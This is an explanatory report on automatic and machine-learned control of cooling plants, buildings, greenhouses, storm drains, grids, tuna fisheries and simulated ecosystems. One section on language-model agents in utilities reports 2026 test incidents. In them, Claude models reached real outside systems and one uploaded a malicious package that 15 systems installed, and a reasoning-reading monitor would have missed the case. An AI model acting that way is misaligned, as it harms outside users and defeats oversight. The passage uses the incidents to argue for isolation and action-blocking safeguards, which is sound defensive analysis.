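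Whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, DeepMind engineers who worked on its successor call that later system reinforcement learning and describe the core algorithms of the two systems as similar.

### How a controller filters its own proposals

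That successor is BCOOLER, which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested on two commercial sites. It ran the chiller plant, the machinery that cools the water used to cool the air in a large building. Every five minutes it went through the following steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on.
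2. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions. Each was a combination of 12 settings, and all of them obeyed fixed limits on the settings.
3. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each candidate and its effect on 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds.
4. It discarded every candidate likely to break one of those bounds.
5. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it tried a less certain one in order to learn.
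6. The building's own management system checked the chosen action, and could modify it before passing it to the equipment.

The fourth step includes a safety margin. The networks start from different random values, so they disagree most where they have little data, and the controller treats the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It keeps a candidate only if

μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread, *u* is the upper limit and α sets how cautious the controller is.

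Suppose the water must stay at or below 7°C and α is 1. A candidate with a prediction of 6.5°C and a spread of 0.4 passes, because the sum is 6.9. Another with a prediction of 6.8°C and the same spread fails, because the sum is 7.2, even though its average prediction is within the limit. The controller also adds the spread when it compares energy use. It chooses a candidate predicted to use 410 kilowatts with a spread of 10, which totals 420, over one predicted to use 400 with a spread of 30, which totals 430. When it explores, it subtracts the spread instead, which favours the candidate with the more uncertain prediction.

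Limits on settings and limits on outcomes therefore offer different protection. The controller can always avoid requesting a forbidden setting, but it can keep the water below 7°C only if its predictions are good enough. Luo and colleagues accepted a few breaches of the outcome limits. BCOOLER broke these limits about as often as the conventional controller did, partly because people had set some of them too tight for either controller to meet.

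Writing down the limits was hard. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions as well as the 24 on outcomes. The limits on actions sometimes contradicted one another and left no permitted action, so the engineers had to go back and ask the managers which limits they really needed.

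The last safeguard is a way to turn off AI control. In Google's data centres, the system switches to a neutral state if it breaks a safety constraint, and operators can leave AI control at any time. The on-site rules that previously ran the cooling then gradually take over again, which avoids sudden changes. This fallback works because the old controller is still installed and can run the plant by itself.

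### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The baseline was a set of rules from Trane, a building-management company that took part in the study. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rules so that both ran in similar weather and with similar numbers of occupants. They discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

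BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the conventional rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane's engineers had tuned those rules before the trial, so the savings might be larger in an average building. This comparison is much better evidence than one with the previous year's energy use. But the savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the machines were near full capacity and the controller had fewer choices. Both trials took place between the hottest and coldest seasons, and a test through a heatwave might have shown smaller savings.

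The conventional rules had kept many settings almost constant, so the first networks trained on old records learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings. They predicted the records well but were useless for choosing an action. The Fraser River records had the same problem, because managers had always let similar numbers of salmon spawn. BCOOLER's own experiments supplied the missing variation, and the engineers retrained it every day. They also had to deal with conditions that changed over time, because sensors drifted and mineral deposits gradually clogged the chillers between cleanings.

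### Later trials and their baselines

Google's work is now several years old. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have become more sophisticated faster than evidence from deployment has grown. One of the more substantial later trials took place in 2024 at a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a controller entirely on 15 to 20 months of operating records from two server rooms, with no simulator, and it set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

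The owner gave the controller more authority in stages. At first it could run only four of the units in each room, while the standard controllers ran the rest. After that worked, it ran six and finally all 10 or 11. It operated for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded the 25°C limit. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 per cent compared with the standard controllers, which adjust each unit separately using its own sensors.

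The savings apply to the air-cooling units, which use little energy compared with the servers. In one room, the units' consumption fell from about 6.0 to 4.9 per cent of the servers'. The largest savings, 20 and 21 per cent, come from a weak comparison, because the researchers measured one to two days of full control in autumn against two days of conventional control in May. However, they matched the server loads, and energy use fell in both rooms when the learned controller took over in autumn. The learned controller also did better in a comparison of two consecutive 14-day runs with four units in one room. None of these tests alternated the controllers day by day, as Luo and colleagues had done.

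The standard controllers are also easy to beat. Model predictive control, which engineers have used for decades, is a stronger baseline. It uses a model of the building to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step, then takes new measurements and plans again. Zhan and colleagues compared their method with a predictive controller only in six-hour runs on a test rig with 22 servers. Their method used less energy in those runs and kept within a stricter limit of 22°C, while two other learned controllers let the air get too warm.

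In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) compared a learned controller with a predictive one in an occupied house in Indiana. Each adjusted the heat pump's thermostat for a month. Compared with a constant temperature setting, and after correcting for the weather, the learned controller saved 20.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3) and the predictive controller 18.1 per cent (4.4 to 30.9). These intervals are too wide to show which saves more. The learned controller kept the house cooler and drew three complaints of discomfort.

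The learned controller's advantage was faster setup, which Mulayim and colleagues estimate would take about six days of engineering work in another house, compared with nine for the predictive controller. For a company equipping thousands of homes, that difference could matter more than a few percentage points of energy savings. They also cite an earlier test in a commercial building, where a predictive controller saved over 50 per cent and a learned one 48 per cent. Failures in that test often came from faulty communication between the software and the equipment rather than from either algorithm.

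Conventional predictive control has a longer record than learned controllers. In *From theory to practice*, Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues (2025) found electricity savings averaging 25 per cent in field tests averaging 41 days. Much of what learned controllers save may therefore come from planning ahead, rather than from machine learning itself.

The average savings reported for automatic control in buildings may be too high. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests of both methods in buildings. They judged that 71 per cent used procedures that could give unreliable results. In the rest, the average cost saving was 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings. Only 4 per cent of the research they identified was field tests, and most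 of the rest was simulation.

One common fault is to control a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone. If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from its neighbours, whose own heating has to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out the size of the error. When energy prices change slowly,

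overestimate ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

Here α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and the rest of the building, and α₁₀ how easily it passes between that room and the outdoors. In the simulated example, α₁₂ is 90 watts per degree and α₁₀ is 45, so the overestimate is twice the true saving. Heating the controlled room for five cold days costs $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18 per cent. But heating the rest of the building costs $1.21 more, so the whole building saves only $0.62, or 1.5 per cent. If the controlled room has no outside wall, the building as a whole saves nothing.

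The earlier review included 80 papers on commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the system did not control a whole building, and none of the 46 explicitly corrected for this heat flow. The objection applies less to BCOOLER because it ran the plant that supplied whole buildings.

### Greenhouses

A greenhouse has sensors and controls like a cooling plant, but its results take months to appear. Wageningen University & Research (WUR) in the Netherlands has tested algorithms in greenhouses through a series of competitions. The second, held in 2019 and 2020, is the best-known comparison with human growers. Five teams grew cherry tomatoes for six months, and WUR's *Artificial intelligence beats grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020* reports that every team outperformed the reference growers.

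In the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, each team had one compartment with standard heating, ventilation, lighting and irrigation, according to HortiDaily's *Team AuTomatoes wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. The teams used algorithms to choose the climate settings, watering and pruning strategy remotely, aiming to maximise net profit. LetsGrow.com's article of the same name adds that the growers came last, even though they did better than they had forecast.

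The result is impressive, but it does not show how much the algorithms contributed. The main result made up only half of the final score. Sustainability counted for 20 per cent and the use of autonomous techniques for 30 per cent, which growers working without AI could hardly earn. Scoring autonomy also suggests that the teams differed in how much they delegated, and so that the winners were people working with algorithms. Each team had only one compartment, so differences in strategy could not be separated from chance differences between crops.

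Later competitions gave the algorithms more control. In the third, which used lettuce, algorithms chose the settings on their own (WUR's *Familiar face leads Team Koala to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*). The first trial crop grew in 96-square-metre compartments, and WUR's organisers ran the reference greenhouse (WUR's *Succesfull first try out with autonomous lettuce growing*). In the 2024 competition, which used dwarf tomatoes, algorithms took full control in early September. Team IDEAS made the highest profit (WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced*).

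HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* attributes the 2024 victory to an "all-or-nothing strategy" of placing 40 pots on each square metre, more than any other team. A grower could copy that density without automating the heating or lights. One winning crop also does not show how often such dense planting fails.

WUR planned a fifth competition for 2026. Its *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* gives a shortage of skilled growers as a reason for automating. An algorithm that replaces a missing grower still has to cope with broken pumps and diseased plants, and LetsGrow.com's article concludes that greenhouses still need people.

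### Storm drains and water gates

Cities have begun to operate storm basins and sewers automatically, partly because a storm leaves too little time for approvals. In St. Louis, Missouri, a system at the North Pointe detention basin uses forecasts to manage the space available for stormwater. *Optimizing Capacity Management to Mitigate Flooding and CSOs in St. Louis, MO* (2025) reports that the system captured substantially more water and had lower peak flows than a traditional passive basin, whose outlet nobody adjusts. Almost any sensible control should improve on a passive basin, so a fairer baseline would be a simple automatic gate that responds to the water level.

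A larger project in Newcastle upon Tyne, England, aims to reduce overflows from sewers that carry both rainwater and sewage. *Rapid design and deployment of real time control for CSO compliance* describes more than 800 monitors and one working control site, a pumping station that divides the flow between a treatment works and a 19,000-cubic-metre storm tunnel. Software optimises a strategy for the whole network, and local control rules operate within it. The utility planned up to 31 control sites by the end of 2026. The designers expected the full system to reduce spillage by 284,000 cubic metres per storm, which is a forecast rather than a measured result.

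Forecasting and optimisation do not require machine learning, so success in either city would support automation in general more than learned control. Learned controllers are still mostly in simulation. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) applies learned control to ponds like the one in St. Louis. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* applies it to Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark, where people now decide when to open the gates to the North Sea. They have to keep the water level within a target range, let ships through and allow fish to migrate. The researchers trained a controller on a simulation of the fjord, using forecasts of wind and sea level.

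Falling back on the old controls is also harder in water systems. If a cooling controller fails, the old rules can usually bring the temperature back into range. But if a controller has kept a storm basin nearly full to save water for a dry summer, and then loses its connection as a storm arrives, the old float valve takes over a basin with almost no room for the stormwater.

The operating limits must therefore keep the system in a condition that the fallback can handle. Suppose the worst likely storm brings in 8 cubic metres per second for half an hour, and the simple valve can release 3. The basin then has to absorb

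(8 − 3) m³/s × 1,800 s = 9,000 m³

The controller should always leave at least that much space free while such a storm is possible, even if its forecast is for dry weather. This rule would reduce the amount of water stored. It would also need revising as the climate changes, because a storm of 10 cubic metres per second would require 12,600 cubic metres of free space.

### Power grids

Electricity grids relied on automation long before they used machine learning. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and generators adjust their output automatically as demand changes. Control-room staff make the slower decisions that an AI controller might take over, such as which power stations should produce more and which lines to switch off when others are overloaded.

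Most field results for learned control come from sites that use electricity, not from running the grid. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites Google's data centres, BCOOLER's savings and a system that the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS developed with the Vector Institute to cool its network sites. Reducing a building's electricity use helps the grid, but it doesn't test whether a controller can prevent a blackout. A wrong switching decision can overload neighbouring lines and cause them to disconnect in turn, which is more serious than a shopping centre getting warm because of a wrong chiller setting.

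An operator could first run a controller in shadow mode, recording its proposals without carrying them out. Staff could then check how often the proposals broke a limit and whether the controller reacted sensibly to rare faults. But they would not see how the proposals would have affected the real grid. They would have to estimate that with a simulator, or give the controller a small amount of authority, as the Chinese data centre did with its first four cooling units.

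### Language-model agents in utilities

The controllers described so far each do one job. Utilities can now also use language-model agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software. An agent could draft a maintenance report, search old records for the cause of an alarm or, if it had access, change the speed of a pump.

Advice to utilities about AI is well ahead of published results. A white paper from the International Water Association (IWA, 2025) offers a roadmap for adopting generative and "agentic" AI. In September 2026, six water specialists writing in Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* rejected both the promise that such software will transform everything and the view that utilities should simply fear it. They announced a guide to what utilities should do with it today. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, Newton wants managers to train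 staff to supervise automation and question its output, which assumes that people can do this well.

Government agencies have addressed the danger to equipment more directly in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which covers the computers that run physical plant. Under these principles, owners of critical infrastructure should first ask whether they have a good reason to use AI in these systems. If they do, they should examine the supplier's role, keep testing the models, build in human oversight and include AI in their incident plans. Owners may also have legal duties.

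An agent with a general account on a plant's computers is much harder to limit than BCOOLER. Every action BCOOLER could take was a list of 12 settings, so ordinary software could check each one. An agent that can write and run its own commands isn't limited to a fixed set of settings. A utility could restore the protection by letting the agent submit only a proposed pump speed or gate position, which a separate controller would accept or reject by fixed rules that the agent has no password to change.

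Incidents in 2026 showed a practical need for this precaution. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, it usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

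Utilities also test new software on simulated plants. An engineer might tell an agent it is working on a training copy of a pumping station when a wrong network setting has connected it to the real one. The agent's judgement about whether the station is real would be poor protection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so a test system should have no physical or network route to live equipment.

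Monitoring needs the same independence. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The equivalent at a pumping station is a limit based on measured pressure and flow, regardless of the agent's explanation.

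In these tests, people had asked the models to attack a target and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its newer models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of attempts in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, down from 80 per cent. The incidents show that a written instruction about what an agent can reach cannot replace a barrier that blocks access, although they do not show that an agent would damage a water plant.

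### Why cooling was a favourable case

Cooling controllers had several advantages that systems managing other resources may lack. They received about 300 sets of measurements a day, and an electricity meter could measure how well they met their aim. A bad setting was usually easy to reverse, and the previous controller was ready to take over. The owner who chose the limits also bore the consequences of most mistakes, whereas a river authority's mistakes harm people downstream.

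Greenhouses also have sensors and a clear aim, but a grower who ruins a crop waits months for another chance. Stormwater basins give quick feedback, but the storms that matter most are rare, so a controller could work well through three years of ordinary rain without anyone learning how it handles an extreme flood.

For most of these systems, nobody has compared a learned controller with a well-run conventional one under equal conditions. Luo and colleagues came closest, alternating days between a learned controller and tuned rules in commercial buildings, but they did not test predictive control. Google's baseline was its own past performance, the Chinese data centre's was standard controllers, and St. Louis's was a basin with no control. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* points out that research on data-centre cooling lacks even classical optimisation, a standard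 and transparent engineering method.

Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed reported the cost of installing, running and maintaining the controller, or discussed the difficulties of doing so. A building owner can therefore estimate how much energy a learned controller might save, but not whether it would be worth buying instead of having an engineer tune the existing one.

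## How automatic control has performed in fisheries, ecosystems and climate simulations

A formula has guided the catch limit for southern bluefin tuna since 2012, although feedback is much slower than in a cooling system, where operators can see within minutes whether a new setting works. The countries that fish for the tuna wait about two years for an estimate of the number of two-year-olds in the sea, and a stock they overfish may take decades to recover. The formula uses no AI, but it has a long public record, whereas researchers have mostly tested machine-learned fishing rules on simulated fish stocks.

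### Testing a catch rule before anyone fishes under it

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a total catch limit and divides it among its members, which include Japan, Australia and Indonesia. In 2009 its scientists put the spawning stock at 3 to 8 per cent of its original size. Views conflicted on how productive the stock was and how to assess it, and the members had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit. CCSBT says that decision-making broke down.

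According to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2011), the members cut the catch limit by a fifth in 2009, from 11,810 tonnes to an average of 9,449. They also agreed that the limit would fall to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes if by 2012 they had no formula for setting it, unless they decided otherwise. This gave them a reason to agree on a formula, and they adopted one, the Bali Procedure, in 2011.

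The formula is a harvest control rule. The Commission calls the whole package of data, calculations and formula a management procedure, and its scientists tested candidates by simulation before the members chose one. Such a test, known as management strategy evaluation, works like this:

1. Scientists build a set of population models that fit the existing records but differ on what nobody knows, such as how fast the stock can grow.
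2. For each model, a computer generates the survey results that scientists would get, including realistic errors.
3. The candidate rule sets a catch from those surveys alone. The simulated fleet takes the catch, the population responds, and the cycle repeats for decades.
4. Analysts count how many runs reach the target and adjust the rule until the share matches what the managers asked for.

The managers have to choose the target and the chance of reaching it. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2012) states that the Bali Procedure aims for a 70 per cent chance of restoring the stock to 20 per cent of its original size by 2035. Its replacement, the Cape Town Procedure of 2019, aims for a 50 per cent chance of reaching 30 per cent by the same year. For a given target, a higher chance of success would generally mean smaller catches in the meantime.

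### How the formula set the limit for 2027

The Cape Town Procedure uses three kinds of data:

- **Gene tagging** counts young fish. Scientists take a little tissue from two-year-olds and release them. A year later they sample the catch of three-year-olds and look for the same DNA. The estimate is the number tagged times the number sampled, divided by the number of matches. In 2017 that was 6,480 × 11,932 ÷ 67, or about 1.15 million fish.
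- **The catch rate** is how many tuna Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing, after a statistical adjustment for where and when they fish.
- **Close-kin data** track the adults. The fewer adults there are, the more often a sampled juvenile's parent turns up among the sampled adults. Bravington, Grewe and Davies (2016), in *Absolute abundance of southern bluefin tuna estimated by close-kin mark-recapture*, found 45 parent–offspring pairs in 14,000 tissue samples. The method helps because conventional fishery data had given a poor picture of this species.

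The rule combines them as follows:

next limit = current limit × (1 + *C* + *P*) × *G*

*C* comes from the catch rate, *P* from the close-kin pairs and *G* from gene tagging. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the values for the years 2027 to 2029. Gene tagging put the number of young fish at 1.83 million on average, within the range of 1 to 2.6 million in which the rule makes no change, so *G* was 1. The close-kin trend was very slightly positive, which made *P* 0.0084. The catch-rate index averaged 1.99 over four years, well above 1.42, the level at which it starts to raise the limit. The rule multiplies the proportional excess by 0.9:

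*C* = 0.9 × (1.99 ÷ 1.42 − 1) ≈ 0.3613

The formula therefore gave 20,647 × 1.3697, or about 28,280 tonnes, an increase of more than 7,600. But the procedure caps any change at 3,000 tonnes, so the scientists recommended 23,647 tonnes.

Nearly all of the increase came from the catch rate. If the index had stayed in its neutral range, the limit would have risen by only about 174 tonnes. The cap also protected the result against moderate errors in the index, which could have been almost 18 per cent lower without changing the recommendation.

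### When people may suspend the rule

Tests show how a rule performs only under the conditions they cover. The members therefore reserved the right to set a different limit if they had information that the procedure did not already use. Under CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* (2020), the scientific committee checks every year whether the data, the fish population, the fleet or the total catch have moved outside what the simulations covered. A catch rate beyond the simulated range is an "exceptional circumstance", and so is a gap in the data that prevents the calculation.

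The committee then judges how serious the problem is. It can advise a different limit, call for more data or start work on a new rule. It cannot use the clause for small adjustments, which CCSBT calls "tinkering".

Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025) raise doubts about the catch rate itself in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*. The Japanese fleet now fishes in fewer places, and the statistical model estimates catch rates for the rest. For 2022 to 2024, it predicted high catch rates in areas where nobody had fished. Crews may also have kept or sought more small fish than before. The latest catch-rate value was at the edge of the simulated range.

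Gene tagging also had problems, because the Commission reduced funding for it in 2024 and then changed the programme, so the data would no longer match those in the tests. An agency can thus weaken an automatic rule by changing the data it uses, even if the formula stays the same. Preece and colleagues advised keeping the new limit, reviewing the catch-rate index, and developing a new procedure if the changes to gene tagging continued.

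A year later, CCSBT reports, the committee did declare the high catch rate for 2025 an exceptional circumstance, but it kept its advice because the trend was upward and it considered the risk to the stock low. The members then adopted 23,647 tonnes. The committee's reasoning looks partly circular, since the upward trend came from the index in doubt. The full stock assessment of 2026 is more broadly reassuring. It estimated that fishing was killing tuna at about 55 per cent of the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch.

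The committee did not use the clause to change a limit in any of the cases that CCSBT describes. In 2012, for example, an aerial survey found very few young fish, but the scientists left the rule alone because they had already shown that it could cope with several poor years. A committee that stepped in whenever the data looked odd would bring back the bargaining that the rule replaced. A cut that members did not want would be a harder test, but the stock is recovering and has not yet required one.

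ICCAT, which manages Atlantic tuna, has a similar clause for bluefin (ICCAT, 2023). An agency could also apply the annual check to a more complex rule, such as a neural network, if someone had recorded the range of conditions it was trained on.

### Did the rule rebuild the stock?

| Year | Estimated stock, as a share of its original level | Catch limit the members set |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3–8% | 9,449 tonnes on average for 2010–11 |
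| 2011 | 3–7% | 10,449 tonnes for 2012 |
| 2023 | 23% | 20,647 tonnes a year for 2024–26 |
| 2026 | 28% | 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–29 |

The first two estimates measure the weight of spawning fish and the last two their total reproductive output, so the comparison is rough. Still, the limit has more than doubled while the stock has grown, and CCSBT now expects to reach its 30 per cent target by 2028, seven years early. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (2015) presented the procedure as a way to rebuild the stock without closing the fishery. At the time, some people predicted that certain tuna stocks would collapse even if all commercial fishing stopped.

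The formula deserves only part of the credit. Members negotiated the 20 per cent cut before the formula existed, and had already held Japan's share at 3,000 tonnes from 2007 after a review found anomalies in the Japanese tuna market. Nobody can observe how the same stock would have fared without the formula. But members stopped fighting over the total catch, which supports the argument that commitment to a rule helps officials resist short-term pressure.

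The members continued to fight over their shares. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) describes the total as uncontroversial and its division among countries as contentious. Indonesia, with less than 6 per cent of the catch, wanted more. The members agreed on shares for 2027 to 2029 only the following year, by negotiation.

### Learned rules for simulated fisheries

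A management strategy evaluation tests only rules that people have proposed, so it can miss good rules that nobody thought of. Reinforcement learning can search a much larger set. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) began with a problem mathematicians had already solved. They simulated one fish stock with random growth. The best rule for such a stock is constant escapement, in which managers leave a fixed amount of fish in the water and let boats catch the surplus.

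The program received no description of how the stock grew. Over 100 runs, it did about as well as the best rule. Its quotas were slightly too low, especially for very large stocks, which had seldom occurred in training. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then applied the program to records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. It would have set quotas much lower than the actual catches and eventually closed the fishery, although nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

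Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) tested harder cases in *Pretty darn good control*. They compared learned rules with constant escapement and with constant mortality, which takes the same share of the stock every year. Each run lasted 200 simulated years, or until any species fell to about a tenth of its natural level.

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | The learned rule matched constant escapement, and constant mortality did considerably worse |
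| Three species, one of them fished | All the rules did about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The learned rule beat both others |
| The same, with one species' growth rate gradually halving | The learned rule beat both others |

In the last two fisheries, a predator ate both of the fished species. The learned rule reduced fishing when the predator became scarce. The simple rules could not do this because each used information only about the stock whose catch it set. Taking a smaller fixed share also protected the predator, but substantially reduced the catch.

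A near-extinction in year *t* ended the run and subtracted 100 ÷ *t* points from the score, so the penalty was 10 points in year 10 but less than 1 in year 150. A conservation agency might want the penalty to grow over time or stay the same every year. The simulations also assumed that managers could count every species exactly and that boats caught exactly what the rule allowed.

### Walleye, and what a second measurement is worth

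The same group later tested harvest rules based on surveys with errors of around 10 per cent, rather than on perfect counts. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger, Walters and colleagues (2024) simulated walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in about 30 specially managed lakes in Alberta. Walleye numbers depend on rare years in which unusually many young are produced, and each simulated year had a 2.5 per cent chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number.

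The table compares five rules on three objectives: the total catch, a version of it that favours steady catches, and the catch of trophy fish more than ten years old. Each score is an average over 500 runs of 1,000 years, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
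| The precautionary rule with optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network using the weight of the stock | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network using the weight of the stock and the average fish | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, the scores typically varied by 23 to 25 points between runs, so a manager would have little reason to prefer a neural network to a simple rule. Optimising the settings of the standard rule helped as much as replacing it.

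For trophy fishing, by contrast, the network that also used average weight scored about 30 per cent more than the best alternative. After a bumper year, the average weight drops because the lake is full of small fish. The network then waited until those fish were roughly 8 to 15 years old before allowing a short burst of heavy fishing.

The extra measurement seems to explain most of this advantage, since the network without it did no better than taking a fixed share. A biologist could turn the discovery into a rule that keeps the lake closed until the average fish reaches a certain weight. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues did not test such a rule, so nobody knows how much of the 30 per cent it would achieve. The simple rules used for comparison may also have performed worse than they could have. The precautionary rule becomes a fixed share when its lower thresholds are set near zero, so a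 thorough optimiser should have raised its score on trophy fish to at least 96, but it reached only 89.

### A simulated tipping point

Some ecosystems decline slowly and then collapse, and undoing the last bit of damage does not bring them back. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues simulated an ecosystem that collapses when environmental pressure passes 0.215 on the model's scale and recovers only after the pressure falls to 0.165. The pressure starts at 0.19 and rises every year unless a manager acts. The cost of acting rises with the square of that year's effort.

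The rule of thumb used for comparison offset each year's deterioration exactly, which kept average conditions steady but close to the threshold. Random variation eventually pushed most runs over it. Under the learned rule, heavy early spending moved the ecosystem further from the threshold. This rule earned lower rewards for many years but overtook the rule of thumb by about the 200th time step. Only 3 of its 100 runs declined so far that it stopped recovery efforts.

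The comparison favors the learned rule because nobody tuned the rule of thumb. A manager who spent more in the early years might have done as well. The three runs were abandoned because, under the objective, rescuing the ecosystem cost more than it was worth.

### When the system changes

Simple rules can fail under non-stationarity, and which one fails depends on what changes. Suppose a stock of *N* thousand tonnes grows each year by

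*r* × *N* × (1 − *N* ÷ *K*)

where *r* is its growth rate and *K* is the largest stock the sea can support. With *r* at 0.4 and *K* at 100, the largest sustainable catch is 10 thousand tonnes a year, from a stock of 50. Managers can obtain it either by always leaving 50 thousand tonnes in the water or by catching 20 per cent of the stock every year. The table gives the yearly catch, in thousands of tonnes, once the stock has settled down.

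| What changes | Leave 50 in the water | Catch 20 per cent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Growth rate falls to 0.25 | 6.25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Sea supports only 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If warmer water slows growth, a rule of catching 20 per cent of the stock reduces it to 20 thousand tonnes. A rule of leaving 50 thousand tonnes in the water permanently closes the fishery if the warmer water halves the habitat. An agency cannot tell which rule to rely on unless it knows which change is happening.

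A learned rule can respond to more signs of change, but its developers have to simulate the right kind of change. In the 2023 study, the growth rate halved in training as it did in the evaluation. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also altered the model's parameters at random, typically by up to 20 per cent, and the learned approach still outperformed constant escapement. Because they trained a new program for every altered model, this result suggests that the method works in many simulated fisheries, but does not show how a program trained for one fishery would perform in another. They think success in real fisheries will probably require training across many different models.

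One flaw in their single-species results suggests how a mismatch could do harm. At some very low stock sizes, the learned rule fished heavily, although the best rule would have stopped fishing. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect that the program learned this early in training, when collapse was often imminent and catching the remaining fish brought the highest reward. Once the program had learned to avoid collapse, it seldom reached such low stocks again, so training did not correct the error. If disease or a heatwave caused a real stock to crash, managers would be relying on that part of the rule.

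This gap remained in November 2026. *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) reports that its authors know of no reinforcement learning method for conservation validated under the kind of disturbance climate change produces. The methods they know of also maximise the average result, which can hide a small chance of disaster.

Established programmes have a similar weakness. Chapman and colleagues observe that the duck-harvest models leave out climate change. In the tuna fishery, the observations changed as well as the fish, because the boats that supply the catch rate moved. The tuna scientists noticed because they check every year, and these annual checks may protect a fishery more than the choice between a formula and a neural network.

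### Machines that kill pests

A machine that kills animals makes many small, irreversible decisions, and its accuracy can be misleading. Conservationists in Australia use a device called the Felixer to kill feral cats, which prey on native mammals. When its sensors detect an animal with the shape and movement of a cat, it squirts poisonous gel onto the fur, which the cat swallows while grooming. No one approves the shot because the cat walks past too quickly.

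Suppose 1,000 animals pass such a device, and 20 of them are cats. If it fires at 90 per cent of the cats and mistakenly at 1 per cent of the other animals, it shoots 18 cats and about 10 other animals. The device has treated almost 99 per cent of the animals correctly, but more than a third of its shots have hit the wrong species.

The proportion of wrong shots rises as the programme reduces the number of cats. When only 5 of every 1,000 passing animals are cats, the same device makes 4 or 5 correct shots and about 10 wrong ones. An error rate that was acceptable in the first month may therefore be unacceptable in the last. Managers need to keep checking the devices after the initial trial and decide in advance when to switch them off.

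People can check such machines without approving each shot. Felixers can run in a mode that only takes photographs, so staff can count the mistakes at a new site before loading any poison. COTSbot's developers planned for the starfish-killing robot to photograph doubtful cases for a person to identify later. Photographs also let staff estimate the error rate for each species, which matters because one mistake in a hundred may be tolerable for a common wallaby but far too many for a species with only a few hundred animals left.

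### Steering the temperature in climate models

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Nobody has tried it on a scale that would change the climate, but researchers have used automatic controllers to manage it in climate models. A well-known example is the Geoengineering Large Ensemble, a set of 20 simulations that US researchers ran with a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

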